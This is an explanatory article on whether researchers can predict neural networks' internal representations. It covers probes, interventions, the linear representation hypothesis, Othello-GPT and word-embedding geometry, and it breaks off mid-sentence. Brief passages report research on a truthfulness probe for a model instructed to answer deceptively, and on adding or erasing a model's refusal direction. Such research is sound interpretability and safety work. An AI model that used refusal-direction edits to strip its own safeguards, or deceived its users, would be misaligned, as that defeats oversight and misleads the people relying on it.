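# Predicting what neural networks represent internally: the arguments and their track record

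## What it means to predict a network's internal representations

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them, which a training procedure changes a little at a time until the outputs improve. Anyone who has the finished network can read every number in it, but the numbers aren't labelled. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they do, usually by observation. Researchers run inputs through a trained network and search the results for patterns.

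Some researchers have tried to work out what a network must represent from its training data, task and design, and only then inspected it. Their arguments range from how a language model arranges related words geometrically to whether a trained agent will contain anything that deserves to be called a goal. If such arguments worked, they would be useful because they would apply to networks that nobody has inspected yet.

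### Activations, probes and interventions

For each input, a network computes a list of numbers at every layer, called its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running total, a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes its output from this vector and adds it back in, so the stream at any depth equals the starting numbers for the word plus everything the earlier layers have added.

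A toy transformer with a residual stream two numbers wide predicts whether the next word will be French or English. A formal French sentence enters as (1, 3), and the first layer adds (2, 0) to give (3, 3). Informal French ends up at (3, −3), formal English at (−3, 3) and informal English at (−3, −3). These activations encode two features, or properties of the input. The first number encodes language and the second encodes formality. A feature's representation is the way activations encode it. Both representations here are linear because each feature has its own direction, (1, 0) for language and (0, 1) for formality. The network's last step multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 0, adds the results, and predicts a French word if the total is above zero.

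A researcher who knows none of this can train a probe, a small model that reads a feature from activations. She labels some sentences as formal or informal, fits the probe, and gets the weights w = (0, 1). The probe gives 3 for formal sentences and −3 for informal ones, so it is right every time. But the network doesn't use formality when it predicts a word, because the last step multiplies the number the probe reads by zero. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

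To find this out she has to intervene, which means changing the activations and watching the output. One standard intervention erases the probe's direction from an activation vector h:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Setting the second number to zero turns (3, 3) into (3, 0) and leaves the network's score at 3. Erasing the language direction instead gives (0, 3) and a score of 0, which no longer favors either prediction. A researcher can also patch the representation by copying the first number from a French sentence into an English one, which turns (−3, 3) into (3, 3) and flips the prediction.

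Interventions can also mislead when a network holds the same information in two places. If we widen the stream to three numbers, make the third a copy of the first, and compute the score by adding those two, formal French becomes (3, 3, 3), with a score of 6. Erasing the first number lowers the score to 3, and the prediction stays French even though the network uses that number. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the general warning that unchanged behaviour does not prove the information is unused, since a redundant copy may serve the same function.

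Real networks also encode information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe still distinguished past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy. The figure was 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses, and guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance and nearly the same for both networks. In a second experiment, the inputs were strings of the letters a and b, the answer depended only on the first letters, and a c was inserted at random into half the strings. A probe detected the c with accuracy well above chance.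 We therefore cannot safely infer that a network will not encode something because its task does not need it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran the erasure test on BERT, an early language model. A probe could read a word's part of speech with 89.5% accuracy and whether the word began a phrase with 85.1%. Erasing part of speech cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, whereas removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%. Erasing phrase starts left it at 94.2%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not track a property's importance to word prediction. They acknowledge that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the finding applies to only one place in the network.

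The gap matters most for probes that people want to use as safety tools. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B when it was instructed to answer deceptively. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the model's True/False answer on 13 to 27% of statements. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped the answer on 6%, and removing random features flipped it on 1%.

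A weak probe result proves little either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, probes recover almost no count information from some activations, yet patching those activations changes the model's answer. Patching can also mislead. *Position* (2026) points to earlier work in which the patched direction was not the one the behaviour depended on. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses and then test those by other means.

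Different predictions about a network's representations require different tests. A good probe is enough to test the prediction that a network will encode language, but the prediction that it will encode language as a direction requires a linear probe. The prediction that the network will use that direction to choose words requires an intervention, because probing alone doesn't test whether the network uses what it encodes.

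### Prediction, accommodation and why the order might matter

An a priori prediction about a network's representations is one made before inspecting the activations, by reasoning from the training data, the objective (the quantity that training tries to improve), the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) or the architecture. For the toy network, one could argue that the activations will encode language because half the training text is French, distinguishing the languages helps the network predict words, and training rewards better prediction. This prediction is correct, but one cannot tell from the argument that the network also encodes formality, or whether language will take up one direction or several.

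Such claims differ in whether researchers committed to them before or after seeing the result. A registered prediction is written down before anyone knows the result, ideally with a probability attached. Far more often, a paper presents a derivation and then an experiment that agrees with it, and readers have to trust that the work happened in that order. Sharkey and colleagues observe that interpretability papers rarely show the hypotheses that failed along the way and present only the final description, which gives readers some reason for doubt. In accommodation, the theorist already had the result and built or adjusted the theory to explain it.

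Philosophers have argued for nearly two centuries about whether a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory was built to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate to William Whewell, who held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising fact cannot have done so by luck, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better evidence in itself. It has few defenders now, because whether a fact fits a theory does not depend on when someone thought of the theory. Weak predictivism holds that successful prediction is a sign of something else that counts in the theory's favour.

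Patrick Maher's coin example shows the appeal of the weak view. One person watches 99 flips, recites them back and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts the same 100 outcomes in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both hold the same theory on the same evidence, yet almost anyone would trust the second person's prediction more. The odds of guessing 99 flips by luck are about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so that person probably has a method. In Marc Lange's version, the 99 flips strictly alternate, starting with tails. The two predictions then seem almost equally trustworthy, because anyone can see the pattern.

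Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the difference through overfitting, the mistake of fitting a theory so closely to past data that it captures the noise. They imagine Penny Predictor, who builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who builds hers on all of it. Their test of a theory is how well it will predict in future, and they estimate this with a score from statistics:

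log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. A model with two parameters and a log-probability of −50 scores −52, which is better than the −55 of a model with ten parameters and a closer fit of −45. If a reader has both models and can compute their scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. But if the reader cannot see how the theories were built, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

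Accommodation is sometimes perfectly good evidence. Deborah Mayo's example is a class's average test score: a teacher who computes it from the scores has built the hypothesis to fit the data, and nobody doubts the result. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that accommodation even has an advantage. Someone who has already announced a hypothesis has a motive to distort the data to fit it, while data collected earlier cannot have been distorted to fit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. In interpretability, a milder form of this temptation is to keep trying probes until one agrees with the forecast. Dellsén also notes that a known fact can count as predicted if it played no part in building the theory, as with Einstein and the long-known drift in Mercury's orbit.

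For neural networks, then, the date of a prediction matters most when the theory has hidden room for adjustment. A short derivation that fixes its answer from the training data alone is like the alternating coin, and loses little if it comes after the experiment. Many arguments about representations are looser. They leave open the layer, the kind of probe, and what counts as a "feature" or a "module", and no formula assigns a value of k to the meaning of a word.

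### Four questions to ask of a prediction

1. When did someone make it? It may be registered, derived before the test, or an accommodation. If a paper leaves the order unclear, the weaker reading is the safer one.

2. How many alternatives did it exclude? Mayo calls a test severe to the extent that a false hypothesis would probably fail it. "The network encodes the language of the text somewhere" would survive almost any experiment. "It does so along one direction, and erasing that direction makes it mix its languages" could fail in several ways. The test itself can also be too lenient. Barez and colleagues describe a result showing that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even an untrained network to a mechanism of the researcher's choice. A partial remedy for probes is the control task, in which a researcher trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts that accuracy from the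 real one.

3. Did the test use a toy network or a deployed model? In a toy network the experimenter generates the data and can make the argument's premises true by construction, so a success mainly confirms the derivation. Whether the premises hold for a model trained on ordinary text is a separate matter, and often the harder one. Sharkey and colleagues complain of "streetlight interpretability", the habit of choosing tasks because they are simple to define and study.

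4. Did it hold? It may have held, held in part, held only after its terms were redefined, or failed. The third outcome is easy to mistake for the first. Suppose a theorist predicts one direction for language, experimenters find that the feature fills a four-dimensional region, and the theorist replies that "direction" always meant "small region". The new claim may be true, but the old one failed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends numerical thresholds set before the analysis, because a claim that misses such a threshold cannot quietly turn into a weaker one.

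### Why the record looks better than it should

Even careful answers to those questions rely on a biased sample of published results. Suppose researchers derive twenty predictions and ten are right. If they publish eight of the ten successes and two of the ten failures, readers see an 80% success rate for a method that works half the time. Nobody knows the real figures for interpretability, but the bias very likely favors successes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists negative results, reproductions and partial results among the work that does not fit into papers, and proposes a shared platform to hold it.

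Searching widely within a single study has a similar effect. If researchers try five plausible kinds of probe on each of a model's forty layers, they have 200 chances to find a predicted feature. If each has a 5% chance of a spurious success, about ten will succeed by luck, and researchers could base a paper on any one of them.

Nearly any result can be counted as confirming a forecast that a network will have "structured" or "meaningful" representations, and the forecaster will probably remember it that way. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that many current mechanistic claims lack clear criteria for success or failure, which makes such misremembering easier. Psychology responded to its own wave of false positives partly with preregistration, in which researchers publicly file their hypotheses before an experiment, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*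 (2025) presents that response as a precedent. AI research venues did not require preregistration when *Reproducibility* (2025) surveyed the practice.

Few interpretability researchers write down probabilities for their predictions. Exceptions include a wager over how a network trained on the board game Othello stores the board, and the forecasts about a maze-solving network that TurnTrout invited in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. TurnTrout asked for the forecasts before releasing any findings, citing hindsight bias, and promised to publish the findings whichever way they came out. TurnTrout also warned readers not to treat the post's existence as evidence about the results, since researchers share null results less often.

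## The prediction that concepts are stored as directions

The Othello wager concerned the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. Researchers had seen such directions in word vectors by 2013. In 2016, Alain and Bengio found that features such as the presence of a cat became easier to extract in the deeper layers of vision models, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" caught on after Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used it in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 2 new papers containing the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

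### Why a direction is cheap to read

The usual argument starts from the architecture. A neuron in a typical layer multiplies each number in the incoming vector h by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and replaces a negative total with zero:

ReLU(w·h + b)

If a feature has its own direction, a neuron can read it in one step with weights that point in that direction, and it can combine several features just as easily. In the toy network that encoded language and formality, a neuron with weights of (1, 1) and a constant of −3 responds only to formal French. It outputs 3 for formal French, which is encoded as (3, 3), and zero for the other three kinds of sentence.

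Suppose a different network marked French by giving its two numbers the same sign, so that (3, 3) and (−3, −3) meant French while (3, −3) and (−3, 3) meant English. The two numbers would still determine the language, but no weighted sum could extract it. For both French points to score above zero, 3w₁ + 3w₂ + b and −3w₁ − 3w₂ + b must both be positive, so their sum, 2b, must be positive too. The English points require b to be negative by the same reasoning. The next layer would need several neurons to work out the language, and only the layer after that could use the answer. Neurons are limited and training rewards better predictions, so training should favor the code that takes fewer neurons to read.

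This argument concerns how many neurons a code needs, and a network with neurons to spare can use a code that needs more. It also leaves open which features the network will encode and at which layer. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) suggest ease of extraction as one possible reason for linear codes and leave a complete explanation to future work. Lee and colleagues call the idea largely speculative.

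### What the proofs cover

For the last layer of a language model there is something firmer. The model ends by comparing its final vector f(x), computed from the text so far, with a learned vector g(y) for every possible next token y, a token being a word or piece of a word:

P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. If we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the sum cancels:

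log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king))

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define concepts through pairs of words like these, which differ only in the concept. In the version that *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates, gender has a direction u if the difference between the two vectors in every pair equals αu, where α is positive and can vary between pairs. The log-odds of each female word over its male counterpart are then α f(x)·u, so a single linear probe can read gender from f(x). Adding a vector v to f(x) changes each pair's log-odds by α v·u.

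The definition therefore connects three claims that Lee and colleagues group as the causal form of the hypothesis: the pairs share a direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues introduced the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles, to translate between directions for f and directions for g. Concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular under this measure. Park and colleagues found directions in the language model LLaMA-2 for gender, translation from English to French and several other concepts, though not for the relation between a part and its whole. Golechha and Nandi later weakened the evidence on perpendicularity by showing that even random concepts come out nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. The definition also covers only two-valued concepts with single-token word pairs, and one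 pair may differ in several concepts.

Park and colleagues show what follows if a concept has a direction, and Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues try to show why it should have one in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024). They model text as generated from a list of yes-or-no concepts. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. Each combination of concept values has its own token, so once every concept has a value, the next token is determined.

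Their first theorem assumes that the model has learned the same odds of male to female in every context that leaves gender open, regardless of the other concepts. By the equation above, f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)) and f(x)·(g(woman) − g(man)) are then equal in all those contexts. The two differences therefore have the same projection onto the space spanned by the contexts' vectors f(x), so gender has a single direction within that space. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues concede that it is too strict for real language.

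Their second theorem replaces it with a fact about gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. When a context determines gender, the word of the wrong gender should get zero probability. This requires infinite log-odds, so training keeps lengthening the difference between the two words' vectors. For every pair, training must separate the same male contexts from the same female ones, and gradient descent is known to converge to a single best separating direction. The differences for all pairs therefore come to point the same way, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches 1. The proof holds the context vectors fixed and covers one part of training.

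Jiang and colleagues set out to explain directions that others had already found, so their derivation mostly accounts for a known result rather than predicting a new one. However, they also tested further consequences of the derivation on simulated data and on LLaMA-2.

Neither proof applies to the middle layers. At the last layer, a single multiplication separates f(x) from the prediction, so no later layers can decode a complicated code. At layer 10 of 30, twenty more layers can do so, and the formula doesn't constrain what the activations look like. The theorems therefore give researchers no reason to expect directions in a middle layer. Lee and colleagues also point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear codes in the middle of the network, while the non-linear codes in their review turned up most often at the last layer, where the proofs apply. In one study of six traits,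 including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, linear probes and added vectors worked best at layer 15 of 28. Nobody has a good explanation for this mismatch between the proofs and the experiments.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known test took place in those middle layers. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as E3 and D3, with no board, colours or rules. The network learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, because a copy trained without any games that opened with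 C4 still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer cut the error to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network misclassified about a quarter of them.

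They then tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted the activations step by step until the non-linear probe's output showed that one disc had changed, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edits reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.23 to 0.22, and from 1.76 to 0.18 on boards that no legal game could reach. Edits based on the linear probes did worse than no edit. They concluded that the network's encoding of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

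At this point the hypothesis seemed to have failed a fair test. Nanda reports that Chris Olah of Anthropic had registered a prediction that the non-linear probe was doing its own computation on top of an underlying linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the Othello paper, thought the code was non-linear. This account is second-hand and gives no probabilities.

Nanda noticed a neuron that responded to one pattern of black and white discs on one player's turns and to the reverse pattern on the other's. This suggested that the network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" and "empty" and trained new linear probes. The probes' accuracy reached 99% by layer 4 and peaked at 99.6%, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on the earlier colour labels.

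The old linear probes failed because whether a disc is black depends on the product of two numbers. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and t have the same sign, so that m × t = +1. No weighted sum could read this code in the French example, but a probe with a hidden layer can. Nanda suspected that the non-linear probe had been multiplying ownership by turn. On black's turns, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, and a linear probe trained only on those turns was nearly perfect.

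Interventions supported the new reading. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream at each layer to make the network treat an opponent's disc there as the mover's own. The average number of mistakes fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as good as the 0.12 they measured for the more elaborate editing method. They also found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, that attended only to the mover's earlier moves or only to the opponent's. Another direction encoded which discs the latest move had flipped, and subtracting it cut the average number of mistakes from 1.69 to 0.49.

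From about the thirtieth move, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can recover the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also uses simpler rules, which become good enough as the board fills up. Editing its internal representation of the board still changes its endgame predictions, so it continues to use that representation too.

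### When changing the feature is a discovery

Li and colleagues tested the claim that the network has a linear code for black and white that holds over all moves. That claim failed and still fails. The claim that succeeded was about a different feature. If researchers may swap features after every failure, no result can refute the hypothesis. Anyone can pick an arbitrary direction in any network, define a feature as "whatever makes the activation along this direction large", and claim that the network represents that feature linearly.

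Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They imagine a network that models gravity and contains a neuron holding the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravitation.

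Even so, the change in Othello looks like a discovery. The probes alone would have been weak evidence, because researchers chose the new labels after the old ones had failed. But the interventions and the attention heads provided separate tests that the "mine" and "theirs" labels could have failed. The new feature also explained why the old probes did badly, and why they did better on one player's turns. The choice of labels was not arbitrary either, since anyone could have derived it from the rules: swapping all the colours along with the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged. Nanda and colleagues say they saw this only in hindsight.

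Researchers would have been evading a refutation if the ownership probes had failed too and they had then tried the parity of each row, the distance to the nearest edge and forty other properties until a linear probe fitted one of them by luck.

Olah's forecast came true as stated, but it was hard to refute because it did not depend on colour being the right feature. If Nanda had searched for a month and found nothing, Olah could have replied that Nanda had not yet found the right feature, whereas a single success was enough to refute Wattenberg's view. A forecast that named "mine" and "theirs" in advance would have been much stronger evidence that people can predict a network's representations.

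### All features, or some

Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates two claims that often go by the same name: the strong claim that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak claim that some are. Experiments on Othello-GPT and many on language models support the weak claim, which Smith regards as well established. The strong claim matters to anyone who hopes to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe, because the list would be incomplete if the model also worked in some other way.

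Smith's main argument against the strong claim comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may contain an explicit representation of the board, but it also needs know-how to use that representation. If every piece of know-how needed its own stored description, the program would need further know-how to apply the description, and so on without end. Some machinery must therefore behave correctly without a stored description. A network could "know" how knights move without containing a direction, or any other explicit code, for the rule. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises a related doubt: most computer programs use data structures far more complex than an unordered collection of features, and it would be surprising if networks never did.

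These are reasons to doubt the strong claim, but whether they refute it depends on what counts as a feature. In the discussion under the essay, Smith says that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis, and calls this "a common move". Smith later thought the title should have said that the strong hypothesis *is* wrong.

The hypothesis has already changed once in response to evidence. In Elhage and colleagues' version, features are directions and each has a single dimension. Engels and colleagues then found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Olah responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the claim about directions had been the more important part. Olah also accepted that evidence from a network could refute that claim, in which case "it's back to the drawing board".

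"Direction" can refer to a vector added to activations or to the weights of a probe. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the two change differently when we rewrite the same network in other units. Suppose we double the first number in a layer's activations and halve the weights that read it, so that the network's outputs do not change. An added vector of (1, 1) must become (2, 1) to have the same effect, while a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (½, 1) to give the same reading. The added vector and the probe weights were identical before the change and now point in different directions.

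Arditi and colleagues estimated a direction for refusal, the tendency of a model to decline a request. They tried adding it to activations, which depends on the direction's length, and erasing it, which depends only on the line it lies along. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that they concern different mathematical objects, so evidence for one need not support the other. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch, who co-wrote both proofs for the last layer, calls the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and says he gave up on asking whether it was true in order to work out what it meant.

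### A code that uses size instead of direction

The clearest counterexample to the strong claim comes from a simple task. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one symbol at a time and store information about the sequence in a single fixed-length vector. After the last symbol, that vector has to hold the whole sequence.

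The researchers began with the linear hypothesis, expecting each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for the symbol there. To test this, they learned the best division of the vector into subspaces, copied the contents of chosen subspaces from one sequence's vector into another's, and checked whether the network then produced the expected mixture of the two sequences. When this failed in the smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols, and then a code based on size. The table gives the accuracy of each intervention for vectors of different lengths.

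| Numbers in the vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Size for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

As an example of the size-based code, take two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The network stores the first symbol in a sequence at full size, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth, so A, B, B becomes (1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0, 0.01) = (1, 0.11). To repeat the sequence, it outputs the dominant symbol, A, and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 0.11). It then outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.1), which leaves (0, 0.01), and outputs B again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

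No direction isolates the second symbol. In sequences of three, the first number is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11 when the second symbol is A, and 0.00, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01 when it is B. Any cut-off on the first number puts some sequences on the wrong side, and the second number doesn't help because the two always add up to 1.11. In the trained networks with 64 numbers, even ordinary non-linear probes failed to read the whole sequence at once, and probes succeeded only if they removed the symbols one at a time.

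The result also shows that the argument from efficiency assumes later steps need to read any feature at any time. These networks needed to read the symbols only in order, and because each output was fed back in as the next input, they could remove each symbol after reading it. They also had limited room. Storing every symbol in every position as a separate direction would take nearly 300 directions, while the size-based code needs 30. With more room, the networks used the linear code that the argument predicts.

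It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and they acknowledge that an onion code can't give a network access to its memory in an arbitrary order, which a language model often needs. But language models fit an enormous number of features into a fairly small residual stream, so they may be under similar pressure. The bottom row of the table shows that the size-based intervention also worked on large networks that had linear codes, so a successful intervention does not always identify the code a network uses.

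### A version that could fail

Researchers disagree about what the hypothesis says, yet Lee and colleagues found that they usually take it for granted. Their classification lists 38 papers that rely on the hypothesis to justify a method, such as a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder, and 5 that derive theory from it. By comparison, 11 report supporting examples, 6 report counterexamples and 2 run formal statistical tests. The observations in the 38 papers would still be valid if the hypothesis were false for some layer or feature, but a researcher who never tried a non-linear method can't say whether it would have found more.

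Their diagnosis is that most people have the weak claim in mind, and a claim that some features are linear can absorb any counterexample. They propose that researchers name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs, and choose a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The model represents the feature linearly if there are weights W and a constant b such that

average error of (W·h(x) + b) as a prediction of the feature ≤ ε

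where h(x) is the activation vector at that layer and the average runs over the chosen inputs. They treat the model's use of the representation as a separate claim, with its own test by intervention.

This definition resolves the Othello dispute. For layer 6 of Othello-GPT, with random legal games as the inputs and a tolerance of 1% of squares, ownership meets the definition with an error of 0.4%, but colour does not, with an error of about 25%. If the inputs include only black's turns, colour is almost perfectly readable as well. Li and colleagues, who tested colour, and Nanda and colleagues, who tested ownership, were both right about the feature they tested.

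The drawback is that the hypothesis no longer predicts anything about a network that nobody has inspected. It has to be tested separately for each combination of model, layer, feature and inputs, and success with one is little evidence for another. To predict which features will be linear, we would need a theory of why some are and others aren't. The architecture alone can't explain this, because the same model represents some relations linearly and others not. Merullo and colleagues found one clue in the training data. Relations between words that often appear together, such as a country and its capital, tended to be linear, while rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive, did not.

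## Predicting circles, curves and maps from word statistics

One candidate for such a theory starts from the co-occurrence statistics of the training text, which record how often each pair of words appears close together. In 2025 and 2026, a group of physicists and machine-learning researchers showed that these statistics largely determine the geometry of the internal representations in a very simple kind of language model. Larger models often have similar geometry.

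### From word counts to vectors

The simple model is word2vec, which gives each word a single vector, called its embedding. Training pulls together the embeddings of words that appear near each other and pushes others apart. These embeddings became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. For example, king − man + woman is closer to queen than to any other word.

Let P_i be the frequency of word i and P_ij the probability of finding words i and j near each other. If words fell at random, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, measure the departure from chance with a normalised co-occurrence matrix:

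M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

Two words score 0 if they appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 if they appear together three times that often, and −2 if they never appear together.

They then replaced word2vec's training objective with an approximation that holds for small embeddings. With suitable weights on the word pairs, this objective makes one demand: for all pairs at once, the product w_i·w_j should be as close as possible to M_ij. Embeddings of 200 numbers can't match a table for 10,000 words exactly, but linear algebra supplies the best compromise. An eigenvector of M is a pattern of numbers, one per word, that M multiplies by a constant λ without changing its shape. The constant is the pattern's eigenvalue. The best embedding of word i uses the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues:

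w_i = (√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i))

Here v₁(i) is word i's entry in the first eigenvector. The whole set may also be rotated, which leaves distances and angles unchanged. Training learns these patterns roughly one at a time, largest first. On Wikipedia, the first three corresponded to biography, government and geography.

The approximation loses little accuracy. Word2vec solved 68.0% of a standard set of analogies, and vectors computed directly from M, without training, solved 66.3%. Vectors computed the same way from log(P_ij / P_i P_j), an older choice of matrix, solved only 8.4%. The logarithm approaches minus infinity for word pairs that rarely occur together, so the fit wastes its capacity on them.

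### Why analogies form parallelograms

With this result, a researcher who finds a regularity in the counts can work out the shape it produces. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, did this for analogies. They treat each word as a bundle of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or common and male or female. Each attribute multiplies a pair's chance of co-occurring by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If r and g are +1 or −1 for royalty and gender, and both values of each attribute are equally common, then

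log(P_ij / P_i P_j) = constant + γ₁ r_i r_j + γ₂ g_i g_j

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how strongly each attribute affects co-occurrence. The vectors (√γ₁ r, √γ₂ g) have exactly these products, apart from the constant. With γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.25, king is (1, 0.5), queen (1, −0.5), man (−1, 0.5) and woman (−1, −0.5). These are the corners of a rectangle, so king − man + woman gives (1, −0.5), which is queen.

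The model also explains an odd earlier finding, that analogies survive when researchers delete every co-occurrence of the pairs that define them, such as king with queen and man with woman. Gender affects how a word co-occurs with the whole vocabulary, so the deleted pairs provide little of the evidence for it. With 12 attributes, the model has 4,096 words and a matrix of almost 17 million entries, and the deletion changes only 4,096 of those entries. The change has a size of about 64, compared with eigenvalues in the thousands. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted such pairs from Wikipedia's co-occurrence counts, accuracy on analogies barely fell.

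This model explains a result that was already known rather than predicting a new one. Its assumptions also oversimplify real text, where "bank" has several meanings and some attributes apply only to words with certain other attributes. The parallelograms are inconsistent too. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, another set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

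### Why the months form a circle

Months differ by their position in a cycle, which a few yes-or-no attributes describe badly. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that on Wikipedia the entry of M for two months depends almost entirely on the gap between them. The entry for January and March, for example, is about the same as the entry for June and August. Each row of the 12×12 table of months is therefore the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a table is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves.

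To see why, place the months 30° apart around a circle and give each month the value cos θ, where θ is its angle. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each value with a weighted sum over all the months. The months g steps ahead and g steps behind have the same weight, c, so together they contribute

c cos(θ + 30°g) + c cos(θ − 30°g) = 2c cos(30°g) · cos θ

The factor in front of cos θ is the same for every month, so summing over all the gaps gives the original pattern times a constant. This makes cos θ an eigenvector whatever the weights are. Sin θ is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue, and so are waves that complete two or more cycles a year. A constant pattern is an eigenvector too, but subtracting the average month from each vector removes it.

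The once-a-year waves give each month the coordinates (a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ), which is a circle in calendar order. How much this circle stands out depends on the weights. On Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly as e^(−gap/s), where the year has length 2 and s sets how fast it falls. For many closely spaced words, and apart from a scale factor common to all the waves, the wave with n cycles a year then has the amplitude

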